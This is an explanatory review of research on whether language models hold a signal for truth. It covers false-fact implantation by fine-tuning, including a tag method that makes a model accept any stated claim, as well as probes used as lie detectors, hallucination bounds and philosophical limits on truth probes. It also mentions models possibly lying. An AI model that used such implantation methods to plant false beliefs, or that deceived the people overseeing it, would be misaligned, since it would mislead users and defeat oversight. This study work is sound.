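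Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report more generally that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe it. So if debunking articles repeat a myth often enough, a model might learn the myth from them. This doesn't always happen, since pretrained models know that many well-known myths are false. Their training text presumably also includes articles that state the correct facts directly.

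One kind of warning did work. When researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true, the model did not treat them as true once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that it learned the claims as part of a role, without changing its usual answers.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compared role-like training with training on a coherent story. They chose 12 recent events whose true outcomes Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred, then trained it on a false outcome for each. They produced one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. They produced the other by describing a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. All the resulting models asserted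 the false outcomes when asked new questions, so their answers alone could not show which training had changed the truth signal more.

To measure that, the researchers subtracted a truth probe's average score for statements of the false outcome from its average score for statements of the true one. After training on the coherent story, the difference was negative for most events, so the false outcome now scored as truer than the real one. After training on the instructed answers, the true outcome scored higher. The two training sets also differed in wording, so the story may not be the only cause. Still, the result agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a model can represent the same claim differently depending on how the text presents it.

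A model may still have information about what is true even when a probe's reading changes. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The models then wrote wrong answers, and the worse the training answers were, the less clearly a probe distinguished similar answers from true ones. Yet when the models had to choose between written options, they still gave the true answer a higher probability, so they had evidently kept some information about the right answers.

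### Whether the rest of the signal survives

Implanting a falsehood in a model may change only how it judges that claim, without damaging its general ability to tell true from false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide evidence for this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In versions of Qwen3-8B trained on synthetic documents about one false claim, these words no longer stood out for that claim, but they still did for false claims the model had not been trained on.

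They then tried to make one model accept any claim. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document followed a tag that stated its claim. Some documents had true claims, so the tag did not become a sign of falsehood. After training the model on 10,000 claims, they put new falsehoods in the tag. The model answered simple questions as if these were true, without mentioning the tag, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. The words for falsehood were about as weak as they were for true facts.

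The model had read no documents about these new claims. It had learned that text after the tag agrees with whatever the tag states, and its internal response to a falsehood changed accordingly. This suggests that the signal depends partly on what the surrounding text will treat as true, not only on stored facts about the world. But the new beliefs were shallower than those from training on documents about a single claim. The model gave up the tagged claims more readily when users said that authoritative sources disagreed, especially if the claims were egregious or about events after its training data ended.

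## What happens when facts are rare in the text

A model trained only on true sentences would still get many facts wrong, because text mentions some facts only once and others never. The ways of learning truth from text described so far depend on repetition. The circuit that Ravfogel and colleagues found compares an answer with a memorized one, so it can't work if the model never stored the fact. Checking whether documents agree requires at least two that mention the fact. If someone's birthday appears only in one obituary, a misprinted date there would have as much support as the correct one.

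The style of an obituary might suggest that its author is reliable, but this can't help a model learn a birthday that no document gives.

### Facts that no pattern predicts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculated how often such gaps should lead a model to hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from the rest of the text. It doesn't apply to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get these right without having seen them.

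The argument also depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much skill, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is calibrated too. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole claims. Among the claims that a calibrated model generates with probability z, the average probability in real text is also z. For example, a model might give each of a stranger's 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. In real text, the right date has all the probability and the other 364 have none, so the average is also 1/365.

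Training on next-token prediction tends to produce calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains this with a simplified measure of miscalibration, δ, which covers all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. δ is the difference between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in real text. If they made up 80% of the text but only 70% of the model's output, δ would be 0.1, and the model could lower its loss by raising the probabilities of the whole group. Training should therefore remove most of the gap. OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

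### Estimating how many facts are missing

A calibrated model's error rate depends on how many facts are missing from its training text, which nobody can count directly. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate this number, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the text.

Suppose a text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different stranger's. If we remove one statement, the other nine will still mention the person it was about, unless that person is one of the strangers. So 2 of the 10 statements would have been about someone new to a reader of the other nine, and we can estimate that an eleventh statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

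Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 birthday statements, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of this kind would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model will produce birthdays for such people about as often as the text does, and each guess has a 364/365 chance of being wrong, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false.

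The model may have memorized all 2,000 birthdays that appeared once, so these errors need not involve those people. The single appearances matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from the text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns this estimate into a guarantee, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For our 10,000 birthdays, s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.90. The right-hand side is therefore negative, so the formula gives no useful lower bound on the error rate, and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million examples and the same share of single appearances, the third term falls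 to about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. The paper also proves that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than s. With 100 million examples, some training method would keep it below about 20.1%.

The guarantee assumes that the training text has no errors, that its examples are independent, and that the model is later asked the same mix of questions. It also assumes that the right answer to each question is picked at random from the possible answers. The 2023 version instead requires false claims to vastly outnumber true ones. For the same 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false claims. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, it subtracts about 0.82, so this version is of little use for birthdays. It suits claims with many more false alternatives, such as who ate what, when and where.

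Kalai and Vempala also assume that, after training, no unseen claim is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) notes that under a weaker version of this assumption, the bound no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims. Real facts often break the assumption. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict lunches the text doesn't mention.

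Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination. Most published articles appear in several catalogues and on their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. More text won't necessarily remove the errors that do come from rarity, because in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

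In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns found that the rate of hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases, but the model became less calibrated. The bound predicts this tradeoff, because it allows a lower error rate when miscalibration (δ) is larger.

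### What the bound implies for telling true from false

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also connects these errors to the ability to recognize a true statement. It considers a hypothetical test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The model classifies a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is 1/364 for birthdays. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus δ and a small correction.

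In the birthday example, the model gives every date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off, so it classifies all those dates as invalid, including the right ones. The right dates for unseen people make up 20% of the true half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that 10% gives the same 20% as before.

A probe on the activations can't recover the date either, because the training text doesn't determine it. At most, the probe could detect that the model is guessing.

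### Why a model could abstain

One reply to the argument is that a model could say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts this and describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

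Such a program isn't calibrated, so it doesn't violate the bound. Suppose the text always gives a date, and a model gives the right one for everyone it has read about but says "I don't know" for everyone else. The model assigns a high probability to every answer it gives, but to only 80% of the answers in the text. So δ is 0.2, which cancels the 20% of errors that the bound would otherwise require.

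Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know", because what follows "her birthday is" in real text is usually a date. Later training could encourage it, but most of the tests developers use to compare models don't reward it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

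"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, since its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

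A model can abstain at the right times only if it represents the difference between a fact it has stored and a guess. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theory is compatible with a model representing this difference. A model trained to predict text may guess a date because the text would contain one at that point, even if its activations show that it is guessing.

### When the wording is unfamiliar

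A model may have stored a fact but fail to connect it with an unusually worded statement. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families. They took true and false statements from four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, MMLU exam questions, the science questions of OpenBookQA, and TruthfulQA. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped the true/false labels to match.

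The researchers measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, exp(L), where L is the model's average loss per token. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. They could check that perplexity reflects familiarity because the training text of the OLMo models is public. Versions of the simple statements tended to have lower perplexity when their short word sequences were common in that text (correlation −0.69).

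The researchers used three methods to measure how well the model separated true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether each statement was correct. They trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, so a low score can't come from a probe failing to transfer from one version to another, which caused the early failures on negation.

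For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had AUCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The AUC fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets, most steeply on the exam questions. When the researchers kept only exam questions the model had answered correctly, the AUC was higher but fell at least as steeply.

So the truth signal depends partly on familiar wording, perhaps because a model has to recognize a statement before it can compare it with anything in memory. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the signal only tracks likelihood, which the earlier control probes count against. Perplexity also doesn't fully explain the results. Translation sharply lowered the AUC in Llama 3.1 8B without measurably raising perplexity, and negation changed neither. The negation result supports the view that earlier failures on "not" came from the probes' training data.

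Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because some of the changes may have removed information the model needed. A typo in the name of a town can turn it into a different name or no name at all. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process misspelled text, the signal might appear in a later layer than the one they tested.

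The choice of layers may also explain why the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, seemed the most fragile. It has 80 layers, and the probes read none between the 28th and the last eight. When the researchers asked the model directly about the simple statements, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of layer, it was less fragile than the 8-billion-parameter version.

The two Gemma models showed little or no decline on most datasets. This could mean their signal is more robust, but a probe that barely works on the original statements also has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their size comparison for that reason.

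They also compared exam subjects and found that the signal was no more robust for familiar ones. American history had a perplexity of only 6.3, but its AUC declined steeply, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and its AUC hardly declined. They infer that adding more text on a subject may do little to make the signal robust. This is weak evidence, because the history questions were more than ten times as long. The AUC for electrical engineering also started at 0.64, not far above chance, compared with 0.81 for history. A subject's perplexity measures how predictable its questions are, not how often the training text states each fact. A better test would vary how many times, and in how many wordings, a model reads the same fact during training.

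### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A statement may use familiar wording but be about something the model has never encountered. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that probes need a third category for such cases. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's stored information supports it strongly enough, false if that information supports its negation strongly enough, and "neither" otherwise.

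A probe trained only to separate true statements from false ones cannot classify a statement as unknown. Suppose, in two dimensions, that true statements have activations near (1, 0) and false ones near (−1, 0), so the probe's direction is θ = (2, 0). A statement about an unknown city might have the activation (1, 3). The probe computes σ(2), about 0.88, and classifies the statement as true with some confidence. The second entry shows that the statement is unlike any in the training data, but the probe gives that entry zero weight. The probe's training did not determine where unknown statements would fall, so it could equally well have classified this one as false.

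Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" category they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

Conformal prediction gave the two-way probes a way to abstain. It uses held-out examples to decide which labels are plausible for each statement, and any result other than a single label counted as "neither". The probes still often labelled statements about invented things as true or false with confidence. Conformal prediction wouldn't help in the example above, because a score of 2 is ordinary for a true statement. The two-way probes also transferred poorly from one subject to another. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, chose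 "false" too often.

The researchers' own probe, sAwMIL, combines three classifiers, one for each category, and reads every token instead of only the last. It did better on the subject it was trained on and transferred better to the others. Shifting activations along its "true" direction changed the probability of the right answer more than the probability of random text. This effect was nearly three times as large as with the difference of means, but only slightly larger than with Bürger and colleagues' method.

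Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. The evidence for some third signal is good, but the signal may mark invented names rather than a lack of knowledge. They acknowledge that their invented statements are stand-ins that need further validation. Real but obscure towns would be a harder test, because their names look normal and most models have presumably read little about them.

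They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not encoded as opposites, because the directions of the "true" and "false" classifiers were not exactly opposite. But the third category could produce this result by itself. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1), truth and falsehood are exact opposites. With equal numbers in each group, the difference of means is (1.5, −0.5) between true statements and all the others, and (−1.5, −0.5) between false statements and all the others. The cosine similarity of these two directions is −0.8 instead of −1, because each also points away from the unknown statements.

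### How easily the boundary moves

If "unknown" statements lie close to true and false ones in a model's activations, a probe's boundary may depend heavily on how researchers label them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using the same three subjects and 16 models. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled one group of the statements that weren't labelled true as true, retrained the probe, and counted how often its classifications of held-out statements changed. One such group contained the statements about invented things. Another contained statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". As a control, they used random numbers in place of activations. The table shows the percentage of classifications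 that changed.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8 | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| Well-known fiction | 1.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Random activations | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

The differences fit how the groups were arranged. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. A probe can include a distant group with little change to its boundary between true and false, but a group that lies beside both makes the boundary turn, which puts some true statements on the wrong side. For word meanings, 32.7% of the verdicts changed from "true" to "not true".

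Group size may have contributed, because the collection had more statements about invented words than true statements about real ones. But size can't explain the whole difference. In the medical collection, relabelling the 1,000 invented statements changed over nine times as many verdicts as relabelling the 804 fictional ones.

Dies and colleagues describe this as a test of how stable a model's beliefs are, but only the probe changed, while the model and its activations stayed the same. The table therefore shows how much a probe's output depends on its designers' decisions about unknown statements. In a further test with 21 models, the researchers put 100 relabelled statements in the prompt before asking about a true one. The models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. This test measures the models' own answers, although earlier experiments showed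 that even irrelevant text before a question can change those answers.

### Why "unknown" is not "false"

Suppose a probe labels a statement about a new medicine "not true". The model may have stored information that contradicts the statement, which would be a reason to doubt it. Or the training text may never have mentioned the medicine, in which case the label is no evidence either way. A probe with only two labels, "true" and "not true", can't distinguish these cases. If it is used as a lie detector, it could label a model's guess as a lie. If unknown statements fall on the "true" side of the boundary instead, the probe will label invented birthdays as true.

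The same confusion affects how researchers train and grade probes, because they take their labels from maps and databases rather than from what the model has stored. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which any map shows is false. If Bissau had never appeared in a model's training text, nothing in the model's activations could justify the label "false".

Rare facts also make accuracy figures ambiguous. Suppose a model has stored the facts behind 80% of the statements in a test and has a perfect truth signal for those. On the other 20%, a probe can only guess, so its accuracy will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A weaker signal that worked equally well on every statement could also reach 90%. In the first case, a user should look up the facts the model lacks and can trust the probe on the rest, whereas in the second, any reading might be wrong.

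## Whether a truth signal learned from text is a notion of truth

Even if a probe could classify every statement correctly, including statements about rare facts, some linguists and philosophers would deny that the model had a notion of truth. A statement's truth depends on its meaning as well as on the facts, and they argue that text alone is not enough to learn what statements mean.

### The octopus on the cable

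The best-known version of this argument is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people exchange messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus that has never observed life on land listens to every message. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, describe the question as whether the octopus could learn to play the part of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller say it could not.

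Their argument has three premises: meaning connects words to something outside language, either the things they refer to or what a speaker intends to communicate; the octopus observes only the words; and the arrangement of words doesn't determine what they are connected to. The octopus might learn that messages about rain often come before messages about wet clothes, without learning that either has anything to do with water. The argument is about reference and speakers' intentions. It applies to truth indirectly, because someone who doesn't know what a message is about can't judge whether it is true.

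Chatbots now hold long conversations, which seems to weaken the claim that the octopus could not even imitate a speaker. But they aren't a clean counterexample because, as Cheng and Cotterell point out, the most capable models also learn from human ratings of their answers, which the octopus never receives.

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner that reads computer programs but never sees one run, and has to work out what the programs would do. One reply is that programmers write tests. A program might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions that hold, a learner could learn from them what setting a variable does.

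### How far checks of equality can take a learner

Merrill and colleagues asked how much an ideal learner could get from such assertions. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the right answer. This is far more help than real text provides. The learner must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if, for any two expressions and any context where both make sense, the representations are enough to determine whether the expressions have the same value, without further queries.

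If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, the first string with the same value as "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so both get the same representation.

The method fails when values depend on context. Suppose programs in a language compare numbers n with a secret limit m, which may be infinite. The learner checks whether "n is less than m" has the same value as "True" when n is 3, 10 and 500, and it does each time. These results fit both an infinite limit and a limit of 501, but at n = 501 the comparison is true if the limit is infinite and false if it is 501. However many checks the learner makes, some finite limit would have produced the same results, so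 no learner can be right about every language of this kind.

This result concerns whether expressions have the same value, including truth value, in a context that consists only of text. It depends on requiring the learner to never make a mistake, however large n becomes, and to finish asking questions before it knows which n it will face. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough. A person who didn't know the limit would be in the same position as the learner. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version of the example. They expect natural languages to be harder but don't claim to have proved anything about them.

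Their positive result also leaves open which sentences are true. "Paris is the capital of France" has nearly the same truth value in every modern document, so equality checks would let a learner sort such sentences into two groups. But the checks would not show which group is true, just as agreement alone could not decide between the AAA and BBB documents. To identify the true group, the learner needs to assume that people assert true sentences more often than false ones. Merrill and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect some bias of this kind.

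### Recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell's limit applies to speakers' intentions. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" at his coworkers. The word conventionally means a slab, but the builder means that someone should bring him one. In their model, a speaker chooses an utterance U to convey a meaning M in a context C, which includes both the situation and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning has two parts:

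H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that this is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part is what only the context can resolve. They prove that if p is the probability of recovering the intended meaning from any representation of the utterance, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

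where |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂ is binary entropy. Suppose there are four possible meanings and every utterance leaves two of them equally likely. H(M | U) is then one bit, and the formula limits p to about 81%. The best possible listener would in fact be right only 50% of the time, so the limit is correct but loose. Training on more text can't raise it, because the missing information isn't in the utterance.

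Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on lines from Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often omit pronouns, and about a fifth of the lines lacked one. A simple rule that used the pronoun in the line if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. Classifiers applied to the activations of six models did little better than this rule and stayed below the theoretical ceiling of about 93%. Three of the models had also trained on images.

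The theorem is hard to dispute, but it applies to a listener who has only one utterance. A person who saw a single subtitle would face the same limit. A model that reads the whole script also has the earlier dialogue, which is context under the theory. The limit matters when a sentence's truth depends on what the speaker had in mind, as with "She has left". It hardly restricts judgments about "Paris is the capital of France", because there is little doubt about what the speaker meant.

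### How text could connect words to the world

One reply to the octopus argument is that text carries information about the world because the world helps to cause it. If the people using the cable mention storms mainly when there are storms, an octopus that listened for years could learn when the storm season begins. But it might not know that the messages were about weather, since any world that produced the same messages would fit them equally well.

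The philosopher Hilary Putnam described two such worlds. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about this liquid and could have written the same texts about it. Yet "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. What the word refers to therefore depends on which liquid people were dealing with when they came to use it, and can't be settled from their texts or beliefs alone.

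Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this idea to argue that a model's words might refer to things too. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not have said anything about anyone because, unlike Luke, they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

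A model trained on the sentence that Luke read might refer to Peano in the same way, if it counts as part of that community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether it does. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", a model could presumably learn them from text. If membership requires an intention to use words as other people do, it is harder to say whether a model qualifies. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of models than of young children, who refer to things without being able to explain how. But they accept that someone might reasonably deny that models have intentions.

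Even if this argument succeeds, reference isn't enough for a notion of truth. Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him. The argument would show that the sentences a model reads and writes are about the world, and so can be true or false, but not that the model can tell which are true.

Most people know their own date of birth only from testimony, because someone told them or they read it on a certificate. If this counts as knowledge, learning something from words alone doesn't in itself rule out knowing it. However, people use their own experience to understand what others tell them and to check some of it. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine someone without this advantage, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen on which he can read and send messages. He gradually learns to converse, and they expect most people to accept that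 he can refer to Peano.

I find Izzy convincing as a case of reference but less so as a case of learning what truth is. Izzy can ask questions and get answers, so people can correct him, whereas the octopus and a model in pretraining only receive what people wrote to each other. The comparison with testimony works best for individual facts, such as birthdays, that people also learn from others. It gives less reason to think that a reader whose only evidence is testimony would understand what it means for a claim to be wrong.

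### What a model would need under different theories of truth

Philosophers also disagree about what truth is, and the same truth signal can pass or fail depending on the theory.

On the correspondence view, a statement is true if it matches the facts. To have a notion of truth in this sense, a model would need internal states that are about the world and a signal that tracks whether statements match it. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument bears on the first requirement. The signal could make mistakes, as people do, and still qualify, but it should follow the facts when they differ from what the texts support. The experiments with implanted falsehoods can't settle whether it does, because text was the only evidence the models had. A stronger test would give a model a measuring instrument whose readings contradicted what it had read. If the signal came to follow the instrument when it worked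 and ignored it when it was broken, that would be evidence that the model had this notion of truth.

On the coherence view, a statement is true if it belongs to a consistent and comprehensive system of statements. A signal that marks agreement among texts comes closer to this, but repeating a claim makes it more common without making it fit better with other claims. To separate agreement from coherence, researchers could train a model on text that often repeats that New York is farther north than Rome, but also gives the cities' latitudes, which show that Rome is farther north. The signal would favour New York if it counted assertions and Rome if it measured fit. The models' resistance to the false law of gravity is some evidence that the signal measures fit.

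The usual objection to the coherence view is that two incompatible systems can be equally coherent. When half of their training text followed a consistent false rule, Krestnikov's models preferred neither half. On the correspondence view, the models failed to find the truth, but on a strict coherence view, the text contained no further truth for them to find.

Deflationary views hold that truth has no deeper nature to discover. To call "Snow is white" true is just to assert that snow is white. The word "true" is useful mainly because it lets people endorse statements without repeating them, as in "Everything she told the court is true". To have this notion of truth, a model would need to treat a statement the same way with or without "It is true that" in front of it, and to draw the right conclusions from general claims. Researchers could tell a model that everything on a certain list is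 true, then check whether it accepts each item. Text contains many examples of this use, so learning it from text seems feasible.

There is some evidence of a link between the word "true" and the model's internal states. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of a statement, the model changed its label from TRUE to FALSE. But Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement was correct made the directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the original ones. This suggests that reading a statement and judging whether it is correct are somewhat different processes in that model.

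If the deflationary view is right, a probe can't detect a property that all true statements share, because there isn't one. At most, it detects which statements the model accepts. The next question would be whether this acceptance is anything like belief.

### Standards for calling an internal state a belief

Some critics think the way language models work rules out a notion of truth. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) states that truth is not a relevant criterion for the output of a language model, which statistically recombines the texts it was trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that such arguments confuse what training rewards with how a system succeeds at it. Evolution favoured reproduction rather than true beliefs, yet people track the truth in some areas. This reply shows only that a model could track truth. According to *Still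 no lie detector for LLMs*, whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards give researchers something to test. The table adapts their examples.

| Standard | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Paris is the capital of France" reads as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | Readings on such settled facts are no better than chance |
| Coherence | "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the right of A" get the same reading | "Seven is larger than two" reads as true but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false |
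| Uniformity | One direction works for both cities and plants | A direction works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | When researchers push "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model recommends a newspaper for the rain | The model still recommends the umbrella |

The accuracy standard applies only to questions the model should get right. Someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language would start by assuming that the speakers are right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this standard until the tests included negated sentences. Their accuracy on a set of common facts then fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

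One possible objection to requiring accuracy is that a deceived model could have false but reasonable beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonableness instead, but rejected it because it is harder to test and because true beliefs better explain why models perform well. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially selected or synthetic text. That exception covers the models with implanted falsehoods. Such a model might believe that bakers use 450°F, and the mistake alone would not count against the belief.

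Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both answers. Coherence is too weak a test on its own, however, because "believed by most Westerners" could be about as coherent as "true". Farquhar and colleagues raised much the same objection to unsupervised probes.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Ying and colleagues found directions that worked across five kinds of truth, but probes trained on those kinds failed on sycophantic lies. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers need to know where to look for a belief. If a theory predicted which layer to read for each kind of sentence, a representation spread over many layers could count as highly uniform. The standard therefore partly measures researchers' methods,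 and a model's beliefs could come to count as more uniform without any change in the model.

Use is the hardest standard to test because how a model uses a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, it should predict "is" instead of "are". Beliefs don't allow such a simple prediction, since an honest system and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently. The steering experiments described earlier had large effects on labelling translations but small ones on answering factual questions. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that earlier studies had sometimes found probes more accurate than the models' own outputs. Some researchers concluded that the models were lying. The models may instead have had the information but not fully used it, in which case the signal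 would fall short of this standard.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also remain stable over a conversation. If so, the factuality direction that Lampinen and colleagues studied meets this requirement poorly, since it could reverse during role play.

### Why no probe can be right about every sentence

The most extreme form of uniformity would be a single direction that represented truth for every possible sentence. In *Truth is not a direction*, Abel Jansma argues that no such direction can exist. He adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete truth predicate for itself, meaning an expression that applies to all of its true sentences and no others.

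Jansma's example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. A third label doesn't help, because if the probe outputs "neither", the sentence is false and the probe hasn't labeled it false. The argument works for any probe, linear or not, as long as the language can describe the probe and its outputs.

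Allowing scores between 0 and 1 resolves the paradox for some sentences but not others. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, its score should also be 1 − x, so a score of 0.5 is consistent. But Jansma points out that the problem returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5." A score below 0.5 would make the sentence true, so its score should be high, and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false, so its score should be low.

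The argument is sound, but it rules out only a complete truth predicate. Each example guarantees one mistake, on a sentence about the probe itself. A probe could make all these mistakes and still correctly judge every sentence about cities, sums and translations. The argument also doesn't depend on learning from text, since a panel of human experts would face the same problem with "The panel will judge this sentence false."

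Jansma also tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences but gave erratic scores to the self-referring ones. This adds little to the logical argument, because the model had no information about what score the probe would give. The probe might have done just as badly on a sentence about its scores that doesn't refer to itself, such as "The truth probe's score for the previous sentence was above 0.3." Jansma presents the experiment only as an illustration and accepts that truth probes can still be useful, just as mathematicians have continued their work largely unaffected by Tarski's theorem.
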